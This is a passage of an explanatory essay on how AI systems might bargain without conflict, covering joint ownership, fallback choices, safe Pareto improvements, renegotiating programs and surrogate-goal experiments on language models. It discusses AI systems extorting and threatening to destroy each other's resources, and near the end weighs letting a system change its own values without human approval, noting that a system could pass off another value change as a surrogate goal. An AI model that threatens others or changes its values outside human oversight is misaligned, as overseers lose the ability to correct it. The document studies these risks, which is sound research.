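Two parties could also avoid a conflict between their systems by building a single shared one. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers parties who might jointly own a machine, such as two nations or a couple buying a household robot. They have to agree on its policy, meaning what it will do in response to each thing it might observe. If the terms are too unfavorable to one party, they may get separate machines instead, which for nations could mean an arms race.

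Critch looks for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. If the owners have the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their payoffs. If their beliefs differ, the machine must update the weights by multiplying each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to what the machine observes.

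In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If they start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05, so the robot gives Alice the whole cake. If it looks green, Bob gets the whole cake. Each expects a payoff of 27, compared with 20 from sharing. Any policy with fixed weights would leave at least one of them expecting less than 27.

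The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. A robot that served only Alice would also be Pareto optimal, but Bob would rather buy his own robot. Critch acknowledges that the result leaves out each owner's fallback, its best alternative to an agreement, and lists this as the easiest of six problems still to solve. A harder one is that an owner may exaggerate its alternative to get a larger weight. Joint ownership therefore moves the bargaining from the systems to their owners, who still need a fallback.

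An owner may also want to leave later. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said he was not recommending the scheme as it stood, because people with mistaken beliefs could sign up happily and then lose more influence with every observation. Once Bob's weight was close to zero, he would find a separate robot attractive again. A shared machine does, however, make a lottery easier to enforce. It can draw a random number at the start and follow the chosen policy after that. The losing owner has no machine of their own to fight with unless they build one.

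### Why developers might do better than their systems

Rival developers who don't want to share a machine could still agree on how their separate systems will bargain. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that developers shouldn't leave this to the systems. Separately trained systems may have different rules about which deals are acceptable, or different beliefs about which threats are bluffs. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help. Torges doubts that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev would have been certain to resolve the Cuban missile crisis. If two systems tried to choose a common rule, they would have to bargain over the choice, because each rule would favour one of them.

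Developers have an advantage in choosing a default because they know less than their systems do about who would benefit from each one. Suppose one default leads to a deal of 70 units for A and 50 for B, and another reverses those shares. The systems know which of them is A, so they have reason to disagree about the default. But if each developer thinks its own system is equally likely to be A or B, both defaults are worth an average of 60 units to it. Open conflict would be worth only 30 on average, so each developer would do much better with either default than with none.

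Torges adds that people often care more about avoiding a disaster than about getting a slightly larger share. Negotiators who don't know what the best possible deals look like also have more reason to explore options together and less reason to commit to a favourite.

Even so, Torges gives several reasons why developers might fail to coordinate. If one developer is clearly ahead, it can choose a standard, and the other does best to follow it. In a close race, each may have to choose before knowing what the other has chosen.

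Repeated releases give each developer a reason to hold out. Suppose a developer gets 70 units per release under the standard that favours its system, 50 under the other standard, and 30 from a mismatch. A developer that holds out for one release loses 20 units, but if its rival then gives way, the developer gains 20 on every later release.

The developers also have to know that the problem exists. If they don't, they might still end up with compatible systems by trial and error, or by using the same bargaining software from a third party. But even identical training procedures can produce incompatible systems, because the networks start from different random values. Developers also can't simply write a bargaining rule into a neural network. They would probably have to agree on rewards, training environments or written guidelines for high-stakes negotiations, and hope that the systems learned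 the same rule.

Torges would prefer a single joint system, because it would have no other system to bargain with. But merging two teams is difficult, and Torges knows of no case where rivals merged to solve a coordination problem. Agreements on common standards happen more often and are largely self-enforcing, because a developer that breaks one also harms itself. This is a good argument for a shared trained assumption, but it doesn't explain who would take 30 units from A.

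The argument from ignorance is weaker when one developer already has most of the compute. That developer can guess that a default based on current holdings will suit it, even if it knows little about bargaining theory.

### Stipulating a fallback for moral theories

Philosophers have met a similar problem in a setting where there is no real fallback to discover. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, and treat the theories as if they were bargaining over what the person should do. If p is the person's confidence in the first theory, the chosen action maximises

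(u1 − d1)^p × (u2 − d2)^(1 − p)

Here u1 and u2 are the action's values under the two theories, and d1 and d2 are the theories' fallback payoffs. Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so there is no real outcome of failed talks to use as the fallback, and someone has to choose one.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidate fallbacks. One combines the worst result for each theory, either among all available actions or among only the Pareto-optimal ones. Another is the random-dictator point, where each theory's chance of deciding equals the person's confidence in it. The fallback could also be something outside the bargain, such as the result of doing nothing.

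One of their examples shows how much the choice can matter. Abdullah can fund one of four projects, and is unsure whether all sentient animals count morally or only humans. The first number is the project's value if all sentient animals count, and the second is its value if only humans do:

- Cash for poor people: 10, 10
- Leaflets promoting veganism: 20, 0
- Eradicating a disease: 15, 9
- Migraine experiments on rats: −50, 0

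If he has equal confidence in the two theories and can choose by lot, the formula gives these answers:

| Fallback | Fallback payoffs | What Abdullah funds |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the Pareto-optimal projects | 10, 0 | Disease eradication |
| Worst of all four projects | −50, 0 | Cash |
| Random dictator | 15, 5 | Disease eradication with probability 7/9, leaflets with probability 2/9 |
| Doing nothing, if both theories value it at 0 | 0, 0 | Disease eradication |

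Both theories rank the rat experiments last or joint last, yet including them when setting the fallback moves the money from disease eradication to cash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to count only Pareto-optimal options. If AI designers define the default as the worst available outcome for each system, a system could change the deal by adding a terrible option, as Bob did to Alice.

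The effect can be even larger. Suppose someone has 99% confidence in a theory that slightly prefers one action and 1% confidence in a theory that prefers another. If the fallback combines the worst of the two actions for each theory, the solution is a 99% chance of the first action. Now suppose the fallback is doing nothing, which the second theory rates at least as highly as the first action. If the first theory's gap in value between the second action and doing nothing is at least 99 times its gap between the two actions, the solution is to take the second action for certain. The first theory has a very weak bargaining position because it has so much to lose without a deal.

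*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) uses a fixed division of a person's money as the fallback. Each moral theory controls a share equal to the person's confidence in it, and the division changes only if both theories gain. In one case, Jane has equal confidence in a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. Under the fallback, half her money would go to a fertility project and half to contraception. The effects would cancel out, so the result would have a value of 0 under both theories. Bed nets against malaria have a value of 3 under both, so she spends all her money on nets.

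Jane can set the shares because both the money and the doubts are hers. Rival AI developers have no common owner who can set shares for them.

### Bargaining over the default

If A's and B's designers have to negotiate the default, they need a fallback for that negotiation too. Suppose that without a default, the systems would bargain from the expected conflict outcome, and half of their talks would end in war. A would get 54 units from a deal or 24 from war, an average of 39. B would get 66 or 36, an average of 51. An agreed default that prevented war would save them a combined 30 units on average. The designers' Nash solution splits those 30 equally and gives A 54 units and B 66.

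A default of 34 units for A and 46 for B would produce exactly that deal. The designers would therefore build B's advantage in war into the default. They would not choose 40 each, even though both systems would do better with that default than with none. The failure rate makes no difference, because war would leave each system 30 units worse off than a deal.

The regress ends when designers who can't agree build separate systems, because whatever those systems then do is the final fallback. A negotiated default may therefore reproduce the balance of power it was supposed to replace.

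Torges's point about ignorance is a better reply. If neither developer knows which system will be stronger, both expect the same average outcome without a default, and the Nash bargaining solution is an equal split. This works only if they agree early, because each will learn more about its own position as deployment approaches.

A government could also impose a default on companies under its authority, so they wouldn't have to negotiate with each other. But if the companies are in different countries, their governments may face the same problem. Torges also mentions the hope that AI systems will be reasonable enough to discuss what a fair rule requires and accept the answer, but points out that training may not produce such systems.

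### How the default performs

A fixed division is the easiest fallback to compute because it consists of two published numbers. A return to a recorded state requires complete records, and an arbiter's ruling requires a forecast. Each system can verify the default's terms, but it also needs evidence that someone will enforce them. If the default is a trained assumption, each system needs to know what the other has learned. Torges suggests testing new systems against existing ones in a closed environment, which could reveal some incompatible rules before deployment.

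If a fixed division is well enforced, A gains nothing by threatening B's machines or seizing more units, because neither changes the default. A may instead threaten the operator or the designers. An arbiter is especially vulnerable to threats if it can change its ruling to prevent damage. A fixed division also weakens the incentive to produce. If B builds 10 new units and the total rises to 130, each side gets 65, so B keeps only half of what it added.

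A fixed division, like current holdings and the non-interaction baseline, does not reflect differences in strength, so a system that expects to get more than 60 units from a fight will reject the deal.

A default that favours one side also encourages that side to stall. Suppose the designers give A 65 units and B 25 until the systems agree. A would rather leave the talks open than accept a split of 60 each. The Nash deal of 80 for A and 40 for B would give each system 15 units more than the default, but if B can't run for long on 25, A may hold out for even more than 80. A deadline would limit the delay, but it could make the talks more dangerous, as it did with GPT-5.2 in Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

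## Making failed talks less harmful

A deadline or a stubborn opponent is less of a worry if failed talks do little damage. When A demands 80 of the 120 units and B demands 66, they fight, and the war leaves A with 24 units and B with 36 on average. If they divided all 120 units in the same 40:60 proportion, A would get 48 and B 72. Each would get twice what it expects from war, and neither would have to admit that it had asked for too much.

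Researchers call a change like this a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if nobody ends up worse off no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained. A and B can still disagree about the right fallback, because the change affects only what happens after talks fail.

### The same dispute without armies

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer introduce the idea with an example in which two countries both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide what to do. A commission can demand the desert or give it up, and can do either with or without an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so each commission will raise an army whatever it expects the other to do. If both then demand the desert, they fight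 a devastating war.

The parliaments could agree on a compromise, but they don't know whether it would be better than leaving the matter to the commissions. A parliament that expects its own commission to win the desert will refuse an even split. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the similar example of choosing between letting two people play Chicken and giving each of them $5. The better choice depends on how they would play. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments can't assign probabilities to how the commissions would play. The parliaments appointed the commissions because they trusted the commissions' judgement more than their own, and game theorists have no agreed method for choosing among several equilibria.

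The parliaments can still improve the outcome by changing the commissions' instructions. Each commission may now send only its country's leader to the desert, without an army, and must treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. The parliaments could pay the commissioners accordingly. The commissions face a problem with the same structure as before, so they should make the same choices. A country that would have given up the desert still does, but if both would have gone to war, their leaders now make rival demands and nobody dies. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other gives the same ones, since otherwise one country could send an army against an undefended rival.

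To state the definition, write Π(G) for the outcome when the delegates play a game G, and u for the original players' payoffs. A game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, for every player,

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the delegates. First, delegates never choose an action if another is better for them whatever the other side does, and removing the worse action does not change how they play. Second, delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the units and zero points of the payoffs. The second assumption is reasonable for delegates that care only about their assigned payoffs. It might not hold for real commissioners, who might be bolder if they knew that no soldiers would die, however their parliaments paid them.

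Under these assumptions, deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem becomes much easier if the players can attach new results to the delegates' choices.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses "token games" to make failed talks less harmful. In the paper's version of Chicken, two drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, and a binding agreement turns each pair of words into actions and payments.

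| What the drivers write | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the drivers' preferences among gambles are unchanged, and each should write down what it would have done in the original game. The extra value comes from conceding, an action the second driver would never choose alone, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash; otherwise, both swerve safely.

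This method can't replace war with (48, 72) in the compute example. A and B might have settled on 54 and 66, or on 80 and 40. Both deals use all 120 units, so neither can be changed to make both systems better off. A rescaling that leaves two of A's payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, including the 24 units from war. The designers would have to do what the parliaments did and make the systems bargain as if failure were still worth (24, 36).

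Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider adding an outsider who buys a contract from the players, with a payout that depends on what the players write. With this addition, safe improvements exist in almost every game where the players' combined payoff can vary.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, drop the assumption that the parties can't estimate probabilities. Each party has beliefs about the other and submits the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong, so the programs can still make incompatible demands. Each program can read the other, and contains a default program that says how it would bargain without renegotiation. It then works as follows:

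1. Check whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, follow the default program.
2. Work out what would happen if the two default programs met.
3. If the result is wasteful, compare the improvements that the two programs propose.
4. If the proposals match, carry them out. Otherwise, keep the default result.

In the compute example, the default programs demand 80 and 66 units, and the default result is war. If both programs propose a 40:60 division after a war, A gets 48 units and B gets 72. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention a lottery with the same odds as the war, but a division is easier to enforce because it leaves both systems with more than a fight would.

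A party loses nothing by replacing its program with one that renegotiates, provided that other programs don't treat it worse for doing so. The new program acts as the old one would have if the parties' renegotiation proposals don't match, and the party is at least as well off if they do.

But the parties also have to choose the same improvement. A would prefer to replace war with 60 units each, which is also better than war for both. If A's program proposes that and B's proposes 48 for A and 72 for B, they fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. It is the original bargaining problem with a new set of proposals.

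DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program list every outcome it would accept in place of the default result. The list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks a shared outcome that no other shared outcome improves on for both parties.

Their example is two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. The first owner gets 3 from the first time slot and 1 from the second, and the second owner gets the reverse. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and both get 0 if there is no meeting. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, nobody meets. Each can safely add the third slot to its list, because that slot gives the other owner only 1, the same as giving in. So the other assistant has no reason to make the talks fail to get it.

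### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee depends on each party's worst efficient payoff, which is the least that party gets in any efficient (Pareto-optimal) outcome. In the meeting example, this payoff is 1 for each owner.

Parties can each choose the best program given their beliefs and still leave at least one of them with less than its worst efficient payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party can then extend its program's list of acceptable outcomes so that every party gets at least its own worst efficient payoff. The extended programs are still the best choices given the same beliefs, so the parties don't have to coordinate on a particular deal.

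The proof assumes that everyone knows the available actions and payoffs, and that the actions vary continuously. Each party must also be certain that the other's program won't punish it for renegotiating or for extending its list in this way. Finally, if every outcome added to the lists is at least as good for everyone as the current pick, the rule that picks from the overlap must not leave anyone worse off than before.

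In the compute example, the theorem guarantees neither system more than it would get from war. Any division of the 120 units is efficient, including those that give everything to one side, so each system's worst efficient payoff is zero, while war gives them 24 and 36. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee (48, 72), although the systems can still reach that division if both programs accept it.

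The guarantee matters when failure is worse than giving in completely. In the earlier case where failed talks shut both systems down, A considered shutdown as bad as losing another 50 units. If both systems could stay on without compute, renegotiation would save A from that extra loss. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the guarantee cannot be much improved in general. Even if the programs renegotiate many times and both parties gain each time, some beliefs that meet the assumptions leave the parties barely above their worst efficient payoffs.

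The Center on Long-Term Risk, the London research group where the three did this work, has since acknowledged a flaw in the algorithm that uses lists. The algorithm offers the improved fallback even to a program that has become more aggressive in response, so the other side has little to lose by bargaining harder. The group thinks making the offer conditional would fix this, but has not yet confirmed it formally.

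### Cheaper failure and higher demands

The same weakness underlies the main objection to safe Pareto improvements in general. If failure does less damage, a party has less reason to avoid risks. The Nash deal with conflict as the fallback gives A 54 units and B 66. If failed talks reliably led to a division of 48 for A and 72 for B, B would gain 6 units by making the talks fail, and A would lose 6.

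The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that a party should accept an improvement only if doing so doesn't lead the other side to demand more. One version of this condition, participation independence, requires B's demand to be the same as if A had not taken part. A's program can check this by working out what B's program would demand from a version of A that doesn't renegotiate. If that is 66 units but B demands 80 from the real A, A's program can refuse the 40:60 division and leave B with 36 units from war, so B does better by demanding 66.

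But B can satisfy this condition by demanding too much from everyone. Suppose B is confident that A will take part, so it commits to demanding 80 units from any opponent. A still does better by taking part, since it gets 48 units instead of 24. But if B had not expected failed talks to be less harmful, it would have demanded 66 and A would have got 54. If A turns out to be unable to renegotiate, B's higher demand causes a war that would not otherwise have happened.

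A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, rules this out. It requires B to make the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that A would not take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't decided whether this condition is necessary, and says the precise argument for it is unclear. The example suggests that A has good reason to want it. But it is harder to check, because A would need to know which program B or its designers would have chosen under different expectations, and running the finished program against a different opponent doesn't show that.

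Caspar Oesterheld has raised another difficulty, which is that a safe improvement is better than a particular default but not necessarily better than every other strategy. A might agree that 48 units is better than war and still think it could get 60 by holding out.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A party can also reduce the damage from failed talks by changing its system's goals. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals, which are extra goals that give threateners something harmless to threaten.

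In the compute example with a destructive threat, B could destroy 60 of A's 70 units by using up 10 of its own 30. Suppose A's designers make A dislike the destruction of 10 of B's units exactly as much as the loss of 60 of its own. B can now threaten to destroy 10 of its own units instead. B would lose no more by carrying out this threat than the original one, and A would be just as willing to give in. The deal would still be 55 units for A and 65 for B. If the talks failed, though, A would keep all 70 units instead of being left with 10. With a 10% chance of failure, the average loss would fall from 9 units to 3.

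Even if A has a surrogate goal, B still gains from extortion, getting 65 units by threatening A compared with 40 if it had no threat to make. But unlike a policy of refusing all threats, the surrogate goal leaves B no worse off, so B has no reason to try to defeat it. A's designers also don't need to predict whether B will make a threat or decide what B deserves.

If A responds to both threats the same way, B has no particular reason to choose the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the harmless threat take slightly fewer resources to carry out. For example, A could be just as willing to give in when B threatens to destroy 9 of B's own units as when B threatens an attack that would use up 10. Alternatively, A could become less willing to give in to real threats, but this could backfire if B didn't know about the surrogate goal and attacked anyway.

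### Surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiments on giving language models a surrogate goal. The researchers wanted models to respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat that cost the threatener the same amount.

The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant if the owner refuses, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model had to decide whether to give in,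 and the researchers normally collected 20 answers per scenario.

They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, which they tried only on GPT-3.5. The third split the task into several prompts. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version. The fourth used the same steps but fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

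A model that can identify a threat as a surrogate may be less likely to give in, because refusing won't hurt the user. The three-step method prevents this by using separate prompts, so the model that makes the decision receives only an ordinary threat.

The main measure was the mean squared difference, across scenarios, between two probabilities: that of giving in to the surrogate threat with the method in place, and that of giving in to the ordinary threat without it. Fine-tuning produced the smallest difference, with the three-step method close behind. The simple prompt did much worse on every model. It also substantially changed responses to ordinary threats, on which the other two methods had no detectable effect.

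A model with a surrogate goal might also start trying to stop people from burning money when nobody had made a threat. The researchers tested this with another 1,216 scenarios and found these approximate changes in the probability that a model would intervene:

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|
| Three separate steps | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Just over 5% |
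| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10% |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall, because a model responds normally whenever it detects no surrogate threat. Both this method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Under the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. The simple prompt also lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness, and made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method made models more likely to give in to pointless threats, but the simple prompt had inconsistent effects.

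The three-step method worked badly on GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite the threats and produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers to ordinary threats worked better than fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers. Training on decisions without reasoning worked poorly.

These results show that fairly simple methods can produce the intended behaviour, but the setting was easy. Some models initially refused almost every threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers had to adjust their prompts to get responses that varied between scenarios and ignored pointless threats. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may respond differently to the threats and the methods.

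Each surrogate threat also had an obvious ordinary equivalent, and the model could only give in or refuse. In a real dispute, a company threatened with negative advertising might respond with advertising of its own, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. A real threat might also harm a third party that the surrogate threat would not affect. Most importantly, no opponent in the experiment chose which threat to make, so the study doesn't show whether surrogate goals would lead opponents to make surrogate threats instead of harmful ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest testing how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

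### What the other side must be able to check

B will threaten its own units only if it believes that A cares about them as much as A claims to. B has reason to doubt this, because A's designers would lose nothing if A ignored the surrogate threat. B could test A with sample threats, but A might behave differently in a real dispute. The three-step method is easier to inspect than a fine-tuned model, because B could read the code and confirm that the final prompt contains only the rewritten threat. B would still need evidence that A was running that code. A must also be able to tell whether B has destroyed its units or only hidden them, since otherwise B could fake carrying out the threat and lose nothing.

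Renegotiation programs require more, because each side has to confirm both that the other will accept the improved outcome and what it would have demanded from an opponent that didn't renegotiate. The second fact is about a situation that never happens. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements based on commitments that the other side can check afterwards by observing the game. Such a check could work for a promise to hand over units, but not for a promise about what B would have demanded in other circumstances. The Center on Long-Term Risk is investigating whether surrogate goals could avoid this problem. If B's designers gave B such a goal and left all the bargaining to B, A might need to verify only the goal.

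A and B don't need to agree exactly on who would win a war. B can never expect more than 60 units from fighting, so it always prefers 72. A prefers 48 as long as it thinks its chance of winning is below 80%. They still have to agree on the 40:60 proportion, and each has a reason to argue for a larger share. A simulated contest could settle the proportion if both trusted the simulator.

All these checks have to happen before either side makes a commitment it can't renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. It also warns that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding a system to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The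 group suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult anyone. But this would be dangerous if a system could pass off another value change as a surrogate goal, so developers would do better to choose the goal themselves before deployment.

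## When the parties assume different fallbacks

A and B can agree on every fact about their situation and still go to war. If A starts from current holdings and B starts from the expected outcome of conflict, A demands 80 units and B demands 66. No deal can meet both demands, so they fight. Both choices of starting point are defensible, since many disputes end peacefully with each side keeping what it holds, and B would do better by fighting than by keeping its 30 units.

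Suppose each system must choose one of these two starting points without knowing the other's choice, and each gets what it demands if the demands are compatible.

| Payoffs (A, B) | B starts from holdings | B starts from conflict |
|---|---|---|
| A starts from holdings | 80, 40 | 24, 36 |
| A starts from conflict | 54, 40 | 54, 66 |

A does better on average by demanding 80 if it thinks B is more than 54% likely to start from holdings. B does better on average by insisting on its own preferred deal if it thinks A is more than 13% likely to start from conflict. B's threshold is lower because A's preferred deal gives B only 4 units more than war does. If A's estimate is 60% and B's is 20%, each expects to do better by insisting, so they fight.

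Either system could still avoid the war by withdrawing its demand. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) starts from a 1982 model by the economist Vincent Crawford, in which each bargainer privately knows what it would lose by backing down. When large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement. This is probably because a bargainer that can usually back down at little loss will risk an aggressive demand, and sometimes both sides do so and neither backs down.

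### Learning agents with different norms

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied a similar clash between small learning agents. They had in mind companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without agreeing on norms.

One of their test games was a repeated version of "Bach or Stravinsky". The players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. A rule that maximises the total payoff picks Bach, and a rule that protects the worse-off player picks Stravinsky. The Nash solution is a coin toss between the two, worth 3 and 1.5 on average. All three rules are impartial and set the value of failure at zero for both players.

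In the other bargaining game, agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They had to work together to pick up some of the coins, and doing so produced the largest total but favoured one agent. Under a rule that also valued equality, the less favoured agent could take some coins alone. For comparison, the researchers used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which each have only one obvious way to cooperate.

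Agents trained separately typically cooperated in the comparison games. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with a stranger that followed the same rule and much worse with one that followed a different rule. How much worse depended on which agent followed which rule. On a scale where 0 is complete failure and 1 is the best result under either rule, two coin-collecting agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82. A pair with different rules scored 0.12, but 0.92 when the rules were swapped. Perhaps after the swap each agent followed the rule that favoured the other, so neither had anything to punish. A and B avoid war in the same way if A's fallback is conflict and B's is holdings.

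The agents in the coin game were also trained to punish cheating, and they mistook honest use of another rule for cheating. Stastny and colleagues therefore gave agents a list of acceptable rules. If the opponent seemed to be following a different rule from the list, the agent drew again from the list instead of punishing the opponent. Two agents that accepted both rules scored 0.91. But an agent that accepts either rule follows whichever one a stubborn opponent insists on. The researchers argue that this trade-off is fundamental, because a policy flexible enough to do well against many rules is no longer a best response and can be exploited.

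These agents were very simple and knew each other's payoffs, and they disagreed about the rule while the fallback stayed fixed. A and B agree on the rule but assume different fallbacks. Language models can also talk to each other, which might help them notice a mismatch before it does harm.

### Language models

Negotiating does not reliably produce a deal. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), language-model agents reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials, or 69.4%. Agents with fairness-oriented objectives generally agreed more often than pairs in which both were aggressive. When one agent pushed, the other was more likely to lower its bid in talks that ended in agreement and to raise it in talks that broke down.

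The agents agreed less often when the two kinds of traffic were equally dense. This is a little surprising, since an equal split should stand out when both sides are in the same position. Perhaps unequal traffic gave the agents a visible reason for one side to take more, as ownership does in Hawk–Dove.

Telling agents to be fair may not give them a common rule. In the 135 trials of *Sharing the Road* (2026), the effect of making only one agent fairness-oriented depended on which side it represented. An agent could take fairness to mean allowing for different safety needs instead of giving up road space. Two developers could both train for fairness and still produce systems with incompatible demands.

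In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), GPT-4o agents could match people's gains from trade, but they tended to concede to win acceptance, whereas people kept to limits set by fairness. Two such agents would rarely clash, but a tougher opponent could exploit either of them. The models in Payne's nuclear crises never conceded, so this tendency evidently depends on the model or the setting. To test A and B's problem, researchers could simply tell one model that it will keep its holdings if talks fail, and tell the other that war will follow.

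### Bargaining over the rule

Parties that disagree about how to bargain can bargain over which rule to use, which economists call meta-bargaining. In the procedure that van Damme (1986) analysed in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, each party names a rule and demands what that rule gives it. If the demands are incompatible, the parties discard every deal that gives either of them more than it has just demanded, apply their rules to the remaining deals, and repeat.

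In the tariff example with a risk-averse candidate country, the Nash solution is a tariff of one third. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which sets the tariff at 0.382, so the candidate names that rule and the European Union names Nash's. The first round of discarding lowers the most the candidate can hope for by more than it lowers the Union's, and the candidate's rule then gives a tariff of only 0.356. After the second round it gives 0.344. The Union's demand stays at one third, because removing deals that Nash's rule would not have chosen does not change the deal it selects. The tariff approaches one third, and the candidate gains nothing by naming the other rule.

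Van Damme considered rules that waste nothing, treat the parties symmetrically, do not depend on the units of their payoffs, and respond to risk aversion in a particular way. Among these, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargain. In *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, Trockel (2002) reached a similar result for any number of parties without restricting the rules.

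However, the result depends on the procedure. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out that van Damme's version can leave gains unused and proposed a repair. Economists have also designed procedures that favour Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, so the parties could argue about the procedure instead.

A larger problem for A and B is that van Damme's procedure takes the fallback as given. With linear payoffs, every rule he considered splits the surplus equally, so A and B have no dispute about the rule. If they bargain over which fallback to use, they need to know what happens if that bargain fails. If war would follow, the Nash solution to the new bargain gives A 54 and B 66, which is B's answer. If both would keep their holdings, it gives A 80 and B 40, which is A's answer.

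### Raising the fallback in rounds

Two parties can also settle the dispute one part at a time, so that a later breakdown does less damage. *Generalized Raiffa solutions*, by Diskin, Koppel and Samet, describes a family of bargaining rules in which each step sets a new fallback for the next. In the model in *Integrating Raiffa and Nash approaches to bargaining using interim agreements*, the parties bargain in steps like these, and their payoffs approach the Nash solution as the frictions in bargaining disappear.

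Suppose A and B both accept conflict as the fallback and split half of the remaining surplus equally in each round. The fallback rises from (24, 36) to (39, 51), then (46.5, 58.5), then (50.25, 62.25). If the talks then collapse, the systems together lose 7.5 units instead of 60. This works only if the interim agreements survive the collapse, as the partial settlements do in Esteban and Sákovics.

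In *What if Achilles and the tortoise were to bargain?*, Samet (2009) compares such processes to Zeno's paradox, in which a runner covers part of the remaining distance at each step and never arrives. He proves that no such process can finish in finite time when the possible deals lie on a straight line, as in the compute example. Each remaining bargain is a smaller copy of the one before, so the parties always leave the same fraction undecided. This hardly matters in practice, because less than a tenth of a unit remains undecided after ten rounds.

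Rounds are less useful when the parties don't share a starting point. A and B could begin with what neither disputes. Whichever fallback they use, A gets at least 54 units and B at least 40. That leaves 26 units, and splitting them equally gives A 67 in total and B 53.

However, B has a good reason to refuse the first step. It would leave A 30 units better off than war and B only 4, so B would give up most of its leverage before the two argued over the disputed share. The method also rewards exaggeration. If B opened by demanding 70 instead of 66, A's undisputed share would fall to 50 and B would finish with 55. Diffractor suggested rounds as a way to choose among several ROSE solutions, but had not proved that they would work.

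### Accepting less than a fair share

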